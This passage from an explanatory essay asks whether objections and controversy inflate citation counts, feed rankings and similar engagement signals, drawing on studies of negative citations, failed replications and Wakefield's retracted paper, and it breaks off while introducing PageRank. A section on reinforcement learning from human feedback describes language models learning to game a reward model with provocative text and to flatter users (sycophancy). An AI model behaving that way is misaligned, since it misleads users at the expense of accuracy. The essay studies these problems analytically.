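# Can controversy game engagement-based reward signals? The lesson of papers cited to refute them

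## Citation counts, engagement and reward: the background

Edward Tenner, an American historian of technology, has pointed out that incorrect scientific papers can gain citations from the people who debunk them. Scientists cite both the work they build on and the work they dispute, and the usual way of counting treats these citations the same. Universities and funders often read a high count as a sign of good research, so refuting a wrong paper can raise its standing.

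Like citation counts, search engines, social media feeds and the training of AI chatbots draw on records of how people responded to something, and some of those people may have responded because they thought it was wrong. If a post rises in a feed because hundreds of readers replied to correct it, the feed has the same fault as the citation count, and anyone who notices has a reason to post things that need correcting. How closely these systems resemble citation counts depends on what each one counts and who can act on the count.

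Tenner's own work connects science with popular media. *The Efficiency Paradox* (2018), his book about what goes wrong when people pursue efficiency too far, has a chapter on the failed promise of the information explosion. Knopf Doubleday's *‘Efficiency Paradox’ by Edward Tenner*, the publisher's guide, gives the chapter's subtitle as "How the Quest to Measure Elite Science Empowered Populist Culture." In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tenner described studies in which people rated songs. A small difference in early preference could snowball until it distorted listeners' judgments of the songs' quality. The listeners weren't objecting to anything, but the same effect matters for refuted papers because a much-cited paper is easier to come across, and so easier to cite again.

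### An index meant to expose errors

A citation index lists the later papers that cite a given paper, the reverse of a bibliography. Eugene Garfield, the information scientist who founded the best-known index of this kind, wanted it partly as a defense against bad papers. *Citation Indexes for Science* (Garfield, 1955) opens with a complaint by two other writers that critical notes lie buried in journals while readers keep rediscovering the studies those notes criticize. Someone reading a flawed paper had no practical way to learn that a colleague had since criticized it. With an index, that reader could look up the paper and check everything that had cited it. Garfield thought the index would be worth compiling even if it only reduced the citation of poor data.

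The model was Shepard's Citations, which American lawyers had used since 1873 to trace what later courts had done with an earlier decision. This matters a great deal in a legal system based on precedent. Shepard's attaches short codes to the later cases, some of which show whether the later court followed, criticized or overruled the earlier decision. Garfield's proposed entry for a scientific paper also had codes, but they recorded the kind of document citing it, such as an original article, a review or a patent. He proposed no code for whether the citing author agreed. The omission did little harm for his purpose, because a scholar checking up on a paper would read the citing documents, but it does more harm to someone who only counts them.

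To test the idea, Garfield searched five years of the *Journal of Clinical Endocrinology*, more than 500 articles, for references to a famous 1946 paper by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress. Twenty-three articles cited it. Many of the references were general and told the reader little, and several articles listed Selye's paper without mentioning it in the text. Garfield still took the list as good evidence of Selye's influence, and suggested that historians could use such lists to measure an article's "impact factor." The list did record influence, but a paper can also have influence by prompting a whole field to disprove it.

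### From finding papers to judging scientists

The first Science Citation Index came out in 1964, according to Clarivate, which now owns it. Three decades later, in *Citation Indexes for Retrieval and Research Evaluation*, Garfield (1996) found it ironic that measures of impact had received much more attention than the use of the index for finding information. He blamed the frequent use and misuse of citations to evaluate individual researchers, for which few objective tools existed. In *I Had a Dream ... about Uncitedness*, he recalled dreaming that scholars would one day routinely use the index to avoid unknowingly passing on errors.

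People adopted citation counts because they worked tolerably well. Aaronson (1975), in *The Footnotes of Science*, gathered some of the early evidence. Garfield had listed the fifty authors cited most in 1967. Six already had a Nobel prize, and another six had won one by the time Aaronson wrote. The psychologist Kenneth Clark asked a panel of experts to name the people who had contributed most to psychology, and found that citation counts matched the panel's choices better than any other measure of output he tried.

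In a 1977 test that Garfield described in his 1996 talk, Julie Virgo gave medical experts pairs of papers and asked which was more important. Citation frequency consistently predicted their answers. However, each pair contained a frequently cited paper and a rarely cited one, because Virgo wanted the best chance of detecting a small effect. The result is good support for using counts to tell a prominent paper from an obscure one, but much weaker support for ranking a paper with sixty citations above one with fifty, where a few citations that raise objections could decide the order.

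Careers came to depend on such rankings. Aaronson describes an assistant professor of biochemistry whose university told her in 1971 that her job would soon end, although two comparable men in her department had received tenure. She sued for discrimination, and a central question in the case was how to measure scientific performance objectively. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania analyzed the citations to her papers and to those of every professor in the department, and concluded that her work equaled that of the full professors. Aaronson also asked what happens if people cite a paper because it is sloppy or wrong. The Pennsylvania team's partial answer was to identify the derogatory citations and treat them separately. That requires reading the citing papers, which most people who ask for a citation count want to avoid.

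By the end of the decade, this was a standard complaint. Garfield (1979), in *Is citation analysis a legitimate evaluation tool?*, examined the charge that counts include too many negative citations, which dispute, fail to reproduce or refute the cited work. (Adedayo (2016) reported, from work by the economist Alexander Oettl, that their rate is low but not negligible.) Citation counting continued despite the criticism. Thirty years after Garfield's paper, Adler, Ewing and Taylor (2009), in *Citation Statistics*, a report for the International Mathematical Union on the use and misuse of citation data, observed that the belief in "simple and objective" methods of assessing research was becoming more common.

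Meanwhile, the idea had moved to the web. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, discussed citation indexing in their 1998 paper on search engine design, as infoDOCKET's *Scientometrics Pioneer Eugene Garfield Dies* (2017) notes, and the patent for Google's search algorithm cites Garfield. In that algorithm, PageRank, Brin and Page treated a link much as an evaluator treats a citation, except that links from well-linked pages counted for more. The author of a web page, like the author of a paper, may link to something to complain about it. Tenner had a further worry about PageRank. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Efficiency Paradox* (2018), a review of his book, he argues that random early advantages can hide a bias that becomes lasting.

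### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Citation counts are a proxy for scientific quality, which means people measure them in place of the thing they care about. Proxies can be useful, as when a doctor takes a patient's temperature to check for illness. Problems arise when someone has a reason to manipulate the measurement.

Economists and others call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, gave the version now usually quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

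If scientists mostly cite papers they find useful, and nobody pays attention to citation totals, a high total is decent evidence that a paper is useful. Once hiring depends on the totals, scientists have a reason to raise theirs. They can do better work, or they can do something easier that has nothing to do with the work, such as trading citations with friends. The more scientists take the easier route, the weaker a high total is as evidence of quality, even though the totals may be rising.

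### Engagement and approval

Websites and apps produce far more proxies than journals do. An engagement signal is a record of what people did with an item (clicked, replied, shared, kept chatting), whatever they thought of it. If someone writes on a neighborhood message board that the tap water is unsafe, and forty neighbors reply that the test results show otherwise, those replies will move the post to the top of a board that puts the most active discussions first. An approval signal is a record of whether people liked or preferred an item, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a chatbot's answers.

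Reply counts and citation counts are unsigned signals, meaning that support and objection both raise them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give a signed signal, in which objection lowers the score.

A signal can distinguish support from objection without showing whether a claim is true. Suppose the message board also has votes, and most of the neighborhood already distrusts the water company. People vote up the false warning about the tap water and vote down the engineer who posts the test results. The votes accurately record support and objection, but they favor the false claim. Conversely, even a crude count of clicks will favor accurate items wherever those are the ones people want to read.

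Any engagement-based signal should be checked for whether it separates support from objection, and also for whether it separates true claims from false ones. A plain citation count does not separate support from objection. How well it separates true from false depends on how much more often scientists cite sound work than unsound work, for whatever reason, and that has to be measured.

### How human responses train a language model

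A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a large body of writing makes it fluent without making it a good assistant. To get from one to the other, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in its basic form goes like this:

1. The developer gives the language model a prompt and has it write two answers.
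2. A person reads both and picks the better one. Many people do this for many thousands of prompts.
3. The developer uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers above the scores of rejected ones.
4. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times.

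The usual rule for the third step comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no separate term for truth, so whether an answer is true affects its score only to the extent that it affected what people picked.

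The fourth step doesn't require anyone to read anything, which makes the method affordable but also risky. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and training constantly pushes the language model to raise its score, so conditions are close to ideal for Goodhart's law. Because a reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, which limits the damage without correcting the scores.

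The human responses used to train a reward model need not be choices between two answers. A developer could instead use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, votes, the length of conversations or the number of replies a text attracted. A reward model trained on reply counts would predict replies, including angry ones, and a language model trained to raise that score would move toward whatever attracts them. The standard comparisons avoid this problem because an answer the reader objects to will normally lose. Their weakness is that they can reward inaccurate answers, since the reader may not know which answer is correct or may simply prefer the more agreeable one. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

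### Passive inflation and gaming

A researcher whose paper is refuted has usually made an honest mistake and did not want the refutation. Tenner's observation is about passive inflation, in which objections that nobody sought raise a score. In gaming, a person or a trained model changes its output to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Researchers can also game citation counts. Mind Matters (2021) describes three Spanish researchers who posted six fictitious papers on a university website, each citing 129 papers that the three had written. This created 774 new references with very little work, and the citation rates of the youngest researchers rose sixfold on Google Scholar. The three did it to show how easily anyone could do the same. Researchers can also raise their counts in a more respectable way, by citing as many of their own earlier papers as the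 editor will allow.

Neither trick relies on controversy, because provoking a refutation is a poor way to collect citations. Colleagues may ignore the bad paper, a published reply can take months or years, and the people who write it may well referee the author's next submission. Provocation is much easier and less risky on a social feed, where a reply takes seconds, the poster may be anonymous, and someone whose first attempt fails can quickly try again. The scientific record is therefore better evidence that objections can inflate a count than that people will deliberately provoke them.

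Strathern's version of Goodhart's law concerns a measure that has become a target. Passive inflation needs no target because the measure is flawed from the start, but anyone who starts aiming for a high score can exploit the flaw. A language model can do so without noticing the flaw. Training samples varied answers and reinforces those that score well, so if the reward model modestly overrates provocative text, the language model can learn to produce more of it without any motive of its own or a decision by anyone at the company. Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward signal and how strongly the model is optimized for it, and neither can be determined from citation data.

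## How much refutation adds to citation counts

A refutation can raise a paper's citation count directly, because the critic has to cite the paper and so does everyone who later mentions it to reject it. It may also raise the count indirectly, by bringing the paper to the attention of people who then cite it for ordinary reasons. Researchers can estimate the direct effect by reading the text around each citation, and the indirect effect by comparing criticized papers with similar papers that nobody criticized. Neither method was practical on a large scale until software could help with the reading, so most of the evidence is fairly recent.

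### How often scientists cite to object

The rate of negative citation that Oettl called low but not negligible comes from a study of immunology articles. For *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) extracted all 762,355 citations from 15,731 articles published in the *Journal of Immunology* between 1998 and 2007. A team of immunologists read 15,000 of the citing passages. They marked a citation as negative if the citing author reported a failure to replicate an earlier result, a disagreement with it or an inconsistency with it, and marked the rest as "objective." A statistical classifier trained on the words in these labeled passages then classified the remaining citations.

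The result was 18,304 negative citations, or 2.4 percent of the total. These went to 10,405 papers, about 7.1 percent of all the papers cited in the journal. On average, each of the 10,405 received fewer than two negative citations from the journal in ten years.

Even 2.4 percent probably overstates how often immunologists refuted each other, because the negative category includes mild disagreement. In one passage that the experts labeled negative, the researchers said their result differed from that of an earlier team, which had run its tests with a similar protein and found nothing. They did not claim that the earlier study was wrong, and because the two experiments differed slightly, both teams may have reported their results accurately. About 84 percent of the negative citations appeared in results and discussion sections, where authors routinely compare their findings with other people's,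 compared with 42 percent of the objective ones. But Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have missed subtler criticism, particularly of theories and methods, so the figure isn't a strict upper limit.

Immunology might be unusual, so as a small check the same team read 2,860 citations in mathematics papers from the journal *PLOS ONE* and classified 1.7 percent as negative. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues made a much broader estimate in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (2021), searching more than four million articles from journals of all kinds. They combined thirteen terms that often signal a dispute, such as "contradict," "refute" and "no consensus," with words like "studies" and "results" to make 65 searches. Two people judged a sample of sentences from each search, and the team kept only the 23 searches in which both judges found real disagreement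 in at least 80 percent of the sample.

Those searches matched 0.31 percent of sentences containing citations. The share was 0.61 percent in the social sciences and humanities and only 0.06 percent in mathematics and computer science. Lamers and colleagues favored precision, so their searches missed many disputes. They excluded searches for forms of the word "differ", which matched two million sentences, because too few of those sentences were genuine disputes. Relaxing the precision standard to 70 percent added about 200,000 sentences, which would still leave the share below half a percent. However, the team's definition was broad enough to include sentences that noted a controversy without taking a side. Lamers and colleagues also mention an estimate by Nicholson and colleagues that 0.8 percent of citations dispute the cited work.

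These figures differ by a factor of almost eight, mainly because the researchers defined and detected disagreement differently. In each, objections make up a small part of the total. Even at the immunology rate, a researcher with sixty citations would lose only one or two if an evaluator removed the negative ones, and would still rank above a colleague with fifty. Objections could change that order only if they were heavily concentrated on one person's papers.

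Scientists may have many objections they never publish. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) found that formal comments, the short peer-reviewed pieces that some journals print to correct or criticize a recent paper, had become much rarer over the previous ten to fifteen years. One possible explanation Radicchi gives is that a comment takes as much time and effort as an ordinary article, does little for the writer's career and can make enemies. The immunology data may show similar caution, since authors were less likely to cite a paper negatively if they worked within 150 miles of someone who had written it, perhaps because criticizing a neighbor is awkward or because neighbors can complain in person. The low rate of negative citation therefore reflects the effort and risk of objecting in a journal as well as how often scientists disagree, and it would be a poor guide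 to places where people can object without effort or risk.

### Whether criticism attracts other citations

Negative citations cluster on prominent papers. In immunology, papers that received at least one had a higher median citation count at every age than those that received none. Radicchi found a similar pattern for formal comments in thirteen leading journals. Only 3 percent of the papers in *Physical Review Letters* had received a comment, but the five most-cited commented papers were all among the journal's sixteen most-cited papers. In *Physical Review D*, a paper with a comment had a 15 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent by citations. Commented papers were only slightly overrepresented at the very top in *Nature*, but on average they did better on citations in all thirteen journals.

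Radicchi suspected both that the comments helped make the papers famous and that critics picked papers that were already on their way to fame. The two effects are hard to separate because comments usually come out within a year or two of the original paper, which leaves too little time to see how its citations were growing beforehand. The title of Radicchi's paper suggests only the first effect, that the comments were good publicity.

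To separate these possibilities, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 critical letters, another name for such comments, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and several physics journals. They paired each criticized paper with one that had received no letter but was from the same journal and field, was about the same age, and had a similar number of citations when the critical letter came out. They compared how much each pair's citations grew over the next three years.

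In four of the five groups of journals, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers criticized in a letter and comparable papers. In the fifth, a collection of specialist physics journals, the criticized papers did slightly better, but the effect was so weak that they attach little importance to it. They saw some sign that citations grew more slowly when the letter appeared in the same year as the paper, but could not tell whether this was noise. For scientists whose papers had been criticized, output and the citation rates of new papers changed over the following five years about as much as they did for comparable scientists whose work had drawn no letter.

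Two other studies also suggest that refutation adds few citations. Catalini and colleagues found matches for 7,741 of their contradicted papers, and the two sets had nearly the same citation history until eight or more years after the first negative citation, when the contradicted papers fell a little behind. In a preliminary analysis, Lamers and colleagues found no increase in citations in the years just after a disagreement. The pattern in Radicchi's data therefore probably arose mostly because critics chose papers that many people were already reading.

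Criticism doesn't seem to raise a paper's citation count measurably. It doesn't deter scientists from citing the paper either, which is more worrying. If a published objection showed that a finding was doubtful, we would expect at least some scientists to stop relying on it.

Most scientists who cite a criticized paper apparently never see the objection, although they could find it by looking in Garfield's index. In the general journals, only about 10 percent of the papers citing the original in the first years after a critical letter also cited the letter. The figure was about 15 percent for the physics journals, and both shares declined with time. Papers that cited both tended to be closely related in subject to the original, so scientists citing it from distant fields were the least likely to mention the criticism. Chen and colleagues also recall a case in which authors frequently cited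 a critical article as support for the article it criticized.

Some authors may have read the letter and found it unconvincing, or cited the original for something the letter didn't dispute. The averages could also hide opposite reactions if the dispute attracted some scientists and repelled others, although neither group can be large if so few people know about the letter. A bigger limitation is that many of the criticized papers may have been right. The criticisms mostly concern a method or an interpretation, and when the team read a sample of letters from *PNAS*, they judged only 65 percent to be valid criticism. Tenner's observation is about incorrect papers, so it needs a different kind of test.

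### Papers that fail to replicate

One way to find doubtful papers is to repeat their experiments. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) analyzed eighty papers using the results of three large projects that had repeated studies from leading psychology journals, leading economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. A paper passed if the repeat experiment found a statistically significant effect (one unlikely to arise by chance alone) in the same direction as the original. They then compared the papers' Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019.

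The papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than the papers that replicated. A press release said they "are cited 153 times more because their findings are interesting." Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, that readers would take this for a ratio. The press release was also wrong to say "because", since the study did not establish a cause. UC San Diego's announcement, *A New Replication Crisis*, has the same ambiguity, describing papers in *Nature* and *Science* as "cited 300 times more" if they failed to replicate.

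The real gap is still substantial, at about 16 citations a year, when a recent paper in *Nature* or *Science* typically received around 40 and one in a top psychology journal between three and six. But the failed papers were already being cited more before the replication projects published their results, and the gap did not change significantly afterward. People who cited those papers earlier can't have been reporting a replication failure that had not yet happened, so the gap is not strong evidence for Tenner's claim, as it would be if debunkers had supplied the extra citations.

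Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also collected about 2,500 papers that cited the failed studies after the replication results came out, and could find and read the citation in 83 percent of them. Only 12 percent of those citations acknowledged the failure, even though they counted any mention of mixed evidence as acknowledgment. A failed paper would need about 133 citations a year for 12 percent of them to account for a gap of 16 citations a year. Even the failed papers from *Nature* and *Science* averaged fewer than 133.

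Twelve percent is five times the rate of negative citation in immunology, so some later authors did notice the failed replications. But most cited the original study without mentioning the failure. Some had good reason, because a paper often reports several experiments and the replicators usually repeated only one. Others may have cited a method or an idea that did not depend on the result.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that papers that failed to replicate were more popular because their findings were more interesting, and that reviewers let interesting papers through on weaker evidence. They point out that experts who bet on the replication outcomes beforehand predicted them well. If experts could tell which results were unlikely to replicate, the reviewers probably could too, and accepted the papers anyway. This explanation fits the data but remains a guess, since nobody measured how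 interesting the papers were, and the rejected papers are not available for comparison.

A commenter on Gelman's post offered a simpler explanation. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a fluke, and also more likely to attract attention. Failed papers would then collect more citations even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard. On either account, the citations come from people who found the result striking, which creates an incentive to publish striking results, not to be refuted. The two economists cite Stuart Ritchie's book *Science Fictions*, which argues that the pressure to publish and win grants favors showy findings over modest ones. A scientist who exaggerates a result to attract citations is gaming the count, and this works best if nobody checks the result.

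The size of the citation gap is less certain than its publicity suggested. The estimate comes from 80 papers, a small sample given how much citation counts vary. The estimated gap was largest in *Nature* and *Science*, and in the psychology project alone it was small and not significant. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis which found that failed papers "circulate through the literature as quickly as replicating papers." That finding is weaker than the one from 2021, but it still counts against citations as a measure of quality, because a useful measure should favor papers that replicate.

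Carol Ting, whose letter prompted Gelman's post, objected to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable after one attempt, and Gelman agreed. A repeat experiment can miss a real effect by chance, and a result just short of the significance threshold differs little from one just past it. The study partly meets this objection with two other measures. Papers whose effects shrank more in the repeat experiment tended to have more citations, although this was only marginally significant. Papers that the betting experts had expected to fail also tended to have more citations.

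Another commenter worried that replicators might deliberately choose papers that were both popular and implausible. That would produce a link between citations and failure to replicate even if science as a whole had none. This kind of selection is a serious problem for some replication projects, but less so for these three, which drew on all the experimental papers published in certain journals over a fixed period.

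Later research has not settled how large the gap is. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) used 45,144 articles in the behavioral and brain sciences and the results of 190 replication attempts to test whether citation counts predicted three signs of good research, including the accuracy of a paper's statistics. The counts predicted these poorly. This supports the view that citations do little to separate sound work from unsound work, but it doesn't show that unsound work is cited more.

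The largest recent effort to assess the credibility of social and behavioral research is SCORE, a US government program. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 journals, and about half succeeded (49.3 percent). They did not examine what the successful papers had in common. In a companion study, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues compared different ways of checking a finding, such as collecting new data or reanalyzing the old data. The results agreed only modestly, with the highest of three correlations at 0.30. Given how little these careful checks agree, it would be surprising if any simple count could stand in for all of them.

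SCORE strengthens one part of the argument about reviewers by adding to the evidence from the original eighty papers that experts often recognize a weak result. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), human forecasters predicted whether a finding would replicate with 76 or 78 percent accuracy, depending on the method, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. The SCORE data are public, and comparing the 164 outcomes with citation counts would be a good test of whether papers that failed to replicate are cited more than those that replicated, or only equally often.

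### Wakefield's vaccine paper

A handful of papers could owe most of their citations to critics even if the average is only a few percent. The best-documented case is the 1998 paper in *The Lancet* in which Andrew Wakefield and colleagues linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, describes the paper's fabricated data and hand-picked cases. Vaccination rates in Britain fell sharply and measles outbreaks followed. Large studies, including a Danish one of 657,461 children, found no link. Ten of Wakefield's coauthors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010.

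By March 2019, Wakefield's retracted paper had 1,211 citations in the Web of Science, the database that grew out of Garfield's index. For *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (2019), Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, mostly medical librarians, set out to read all the citing works. They excluded works not in English and those where they could not find the citation, which left 1,153. Two team members classified each work independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

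Of the 1,153 works that cited Wakefield's paper, 838 (72.7 percent) were judged negative. Only 94 (8.2 percent) affirmed the paper, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of those. Most of the others mentioned it in passing or as background. Without the negative works, the paper would have had 315 citations. With them, it ranked ninth in citations among more than 57,600 items on autism. Anyone who used that ranking to find the best autism research would have found a fraudulent paper in the top ten, largely because of works that criticized it.

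Heibi and Peroni (2021), in *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles*, found a much lower negative share. They found 870 mentions of the paper in 615 works and classified 300 (34 percent) as negative, 549 as neutral and 21 as positive. The share is lower partly because they classified each mention separately. An author might describe Wakefield's claim neutrally in one paragraph and reject it in the next. Heibi and Peroni would count one neutral and one negative mention, while Suelzer and colleagues would normally have called the whole work negative. Suelzer and colleagues also had nearly twice as many works, because Heibi and Peroni used only freely available citation data, which at the time lacked the reference lists of some large publishers.

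A citation index counts each citing work once, however many times it mentions the paper, so the 72.7 percent figure is more relevant to citation counts. The figure leans negative because a single critical remark was usually enough to class a work as negative. Even so, supporters were a small minority in both studies.

Heibi and Peroni found that citations kept increasing after the retraction and spread beyond medicine. The social sciences made up under 2 percent of the subject areas of the citing works up to 2004 and nearly 13 percent from 2011 to 2017. Many of the newer citing works discussed the scandal itself or used the paper as an example of bad science. Everyone who wrote about the debunking had to cite the paper again, including both teams who classified its citations.

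Authors have also become better at mentioning the retraction. Suelzer and colleagues found that 88.5 percent of works citing the paper in 2018 recorded the partial or full retraction, far more than the 12 percent that acknowledged an ordinary failed replication. Almost everyone who works on vaccines knows what happened to Wakefield's paper, but a psychologist can easily miss that one of several experiments in an older study failed to replicate.

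Most retracted papers don't follow this pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note earlier evidence that citations fall significantly after a retraction. Refutations probably dominate a paper's count only when the paper is so well known, and its error so harmful, that people keep discussing it for years. The citations also didn't save Wakefield's reputation. British regulators struck him off the medical register, and few scientists would mistake the paper's total for a sign of quality. The inflated count can lead to a wrong judgment only when a reader doesn't know the paper's history or a program ranks papers by citations alone.

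### Garfield's reply

Garfield did not think that negative citations undermined the use of citation counts. In his 1979 paper on the subject, he argued that scientists tend to ignore poor work that is unimportant. They have little time for refutations and will write one only if the work has some substance or hinders their own. A paper that attracts a lot of criticism has therefore affected its field, and the criticism helps the field advance.

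In Chen and colleagues' data, the average criticized paper in *PNAS* had more citations than about 68 percent of comparable papers, although in *Physical Review Letters* the figure was only 54 percent. Catalini and colleagues found that negative citations came disproportionately from the same discipline and from people with professional ties to the authors, such as former coauthors and those coauthors' own coauthors. These people are best placed to judge the work, and they evidently thought it worth answering. Somebody who wants to know which papers a field has been arguing about has no reason to remove negative citations from the count.

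Garfield's argument supports using citations to measure influence, but it doesn't show that influence measures quality, and universities mostly use the counts to judge quality. Wakefield's paper had an enormous effect, most of it bad. A measure that can't distinguish this from the effect of a good vaccine trial is of little use to a hiring committee.

The reply also leaves out the papers that now look most troublesome. Garfield considered poor work that scientists ignore and substantial work that they criticize. Many of the studies that failed to replicate in the replication projects fit neither group, since scientists cited them heavily and seldom criticized them. Tenner's claim is literally true, because every refutation adds to the count. Refutations made up most of the citations to Wakefield's paper, but they add only one or two to an ordinary paper. Scientists who cite a striking but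 unreliable result without comment add far more.

Subtracting negative citations from favorable ones would push the count for Wakefield's paper far below zero. If an evaluator instead removed the citations that acknowledged a failed psychology experiment's failure, an experiment with a hundred later citations would lose about a dozen and keep about 88. Software that sorts citations by their wording could do little about the remaining ones, because they contain no criticism.

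## How counting turns objection into credit

Scientists rarely object in print, but on a website objections can easily outnumber expressions of support. Simple arithmetic shows how this affects a score.

Suppose *n* people read an item. A share *a* respond in support, a share *b* respond to object, and the rest do nothing. An unsigned count adds all the responses, which gives *n*(*a* + *b*). A net vote, the simplest signed signal, subtracts objections from support, which gives *n*(*a* − *b*). *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) describes the same subtraction as a measure of status in networks with positive and negative links between members.

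### Three posts about the water supply

Imagine three posts on the neighborhood message board, each with 1,000 readers. A plain post accurately reports the latest tap water tests. Four percent of its readers respond in support and 1 percent object. A provocative post falsely claims that the water company is poisoning the town and that only a fool would still drink the tap water. Five percent respond in support and 15 percent object. A pleasing post falsely announces that every household will soon get a refund. Ten percent respond in support and 1 percent object.

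| Post | Support | Objections | Count | Net vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Provocative and false | 50 | 150 | 200 | −100 |
| Pleasing and false | 100 | 10 | 110 | 90 |

If the board sorts by the count, the poisoning claim comes first and the accurate post last. If it sorts by the net vote, the poisoning claim drops to the bottom, but the post about the imaginary refund comes first, ahead of the accurate one.

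The net vote would have worked well if more readers had known that there was no refund. Regardless of what readers knew, the plain post was also at a disadvantage because 950 of its 1,000 readers had nothing to say about it. People may be glad to learn that their water is safe without feeling the need to reply.

Objections make up 75 percent of the responses to the poisoning claim. That share is far higher than for an ordinary scientific paper, but close to the share of works citing Wakefield's vaccine paper that are negative about it.

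### The break-even weight

The count gives an objection a weight of 1 and the net vote gives it a weight of −1, but a designer could choose any other number. If support is worth 1 and an objection is worth *w*, the score is *n*(*a* + *wb*). With 1,000 readers, the plain post scores 40 + 10*w* and the provocative post scores 50 + 150*w*. The provocative post is ahead whenever

50 + 150*w* > 40 + 10*w*, which means *w* > −1/14, or about −0.07.

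Even if objections were ignored (*w* = 0), the poisoning claim would still win by 50 to 40, because it has slightly more fans than the test results, although it also offends many people. *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* mentions this shortcut as one way to apply ordinary ranking methods to networks that contain negative links.

The provocative post overtakes the pleasing one only when *w* is above 5/14, or about 0.36. No value of *w* puts the plain post ahead of the pleasing one, because they have the same number of objections and the pleasing post has 60 more supporters. Changing the weight on objections can therefore keep provocation from raising a post's rank, but it can't keep a falsehood that people like from outranking a plain post with as many objections and fewer supporters.

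The break-even weight of −0.07 depends on invented numbers. It equals the provocative post's lead in support divided by its lead in objections, with the sign reversed. If the poisoning claim had 30 supporters instead of 50, the break-even weight would be about +0.07, and ignoring objections would be enough to keep the claim below the plain post. Both values are close to zero because the two posts differ much more in objections than in support. That is likely true of most posts that people would call provocative, so even a small positive weight on angry replies can decide which post ranks higher.

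The weight given to objections also determines how much a poster can gain by provoking them. Suppose an objection counts half as much as support, and someone rewrites a post in a nastier tone, losing 10 supporters and gaining 30 objectors. The score falls by 10 and rises by 15, a net gain of 5. If the weight is negative, each additional objection lowers the score, though a provocative post can still score higher than a milder one if it also wins enough supporters.

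### When a higher score brings more readers

So far each post has had the same number of readers. In practice, more people see the posts a site ranks highly, and some of these extra readers respond too.

Suppose that each point brings four more readers, who respond in the same proportions as the earlier ones. Under the count, the plain post's 1,000 readers produce 50 points, which bring 200 more readers, who produce another 10 points, and so on, until the post has had 1,250 readers. The provocative post's 200 points bring 800 more readers, who produce another 160 points, and it ends up with 5,000 readers. Its final score is 1,000, compared with about 63 for the plain post, so its lead has grown from fourfold to sixteenfold. The number of people who objected, and so helped spread the claim, has also grown from 150 to 750.

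If each point brings *r* readers, the total is *n* / (1 − *r*(*a* + *wb*)), provided that *r*(*a* + *wb*) is at least zero and less than 1. At 1 or above, the audience keeps growing until the site runs out of people to show the post to. With six readers per point instead of four, the poisoning claim would keep growing in this way, while the plain post would stop at about 1,430 readers. Under a net vote, the poisoning claim has a negative score and attracts no further readers. The feedback then favors the refund post, which is false but pleasing. At four readers per point, it reaches about 1,560 people, compared with about 1,140 for the accurate post.

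Real readers would not keep responding in fixed proportions. A post's first readers may be friends of the author, and the strangers who arrive later may object more, which would push the count up faster. Or a good correction near the top may leave later readers with nothing to add. The sociologist Robert Merton called a related tendency in science the Matthew effect. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (Bensman, 2013) recounts his argument that famous scientists receive more recognition for their contributions than unknown ones do. Chen and colleagues found little sign that criticism starts such a cycle in journals, but any particular website would have to be checked separately.

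### Inflation, selection and learning

We can calculate what a formula does with a given set of responses. To show that controversy games a real system, we must establish three more things, and evidence for one may be useless for the others.

For controversy to game an engagement signal, objections must first raise the score. Sometimes reading the formula is enough to confirm this. The ranking must then select the items with inflated scores. This is harder to show, because most rankings combine many signals, and an item might have had the same position without the inflation. Testing it requires comparing the actual ranking with the ranking after objections are removed. Finally, producers must learn to provoke. Showing this requires evidence that people or trained models provoke more when provocation is rewarded, and ideally that they provoke less when the reward stops.

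Inflation is certain for citations, and the high rank of Wakefield's paper among works on autism shows selection, but there is little sign of learning. Web links are a useful second case because search engines use them to determine what people see, and a shopkeeper who wants customers has a strong reason to care about the result.

### Links that condemn a page

Brin and Page (2012), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a reprint of their 1998 paper, give the PageRank of a page A as

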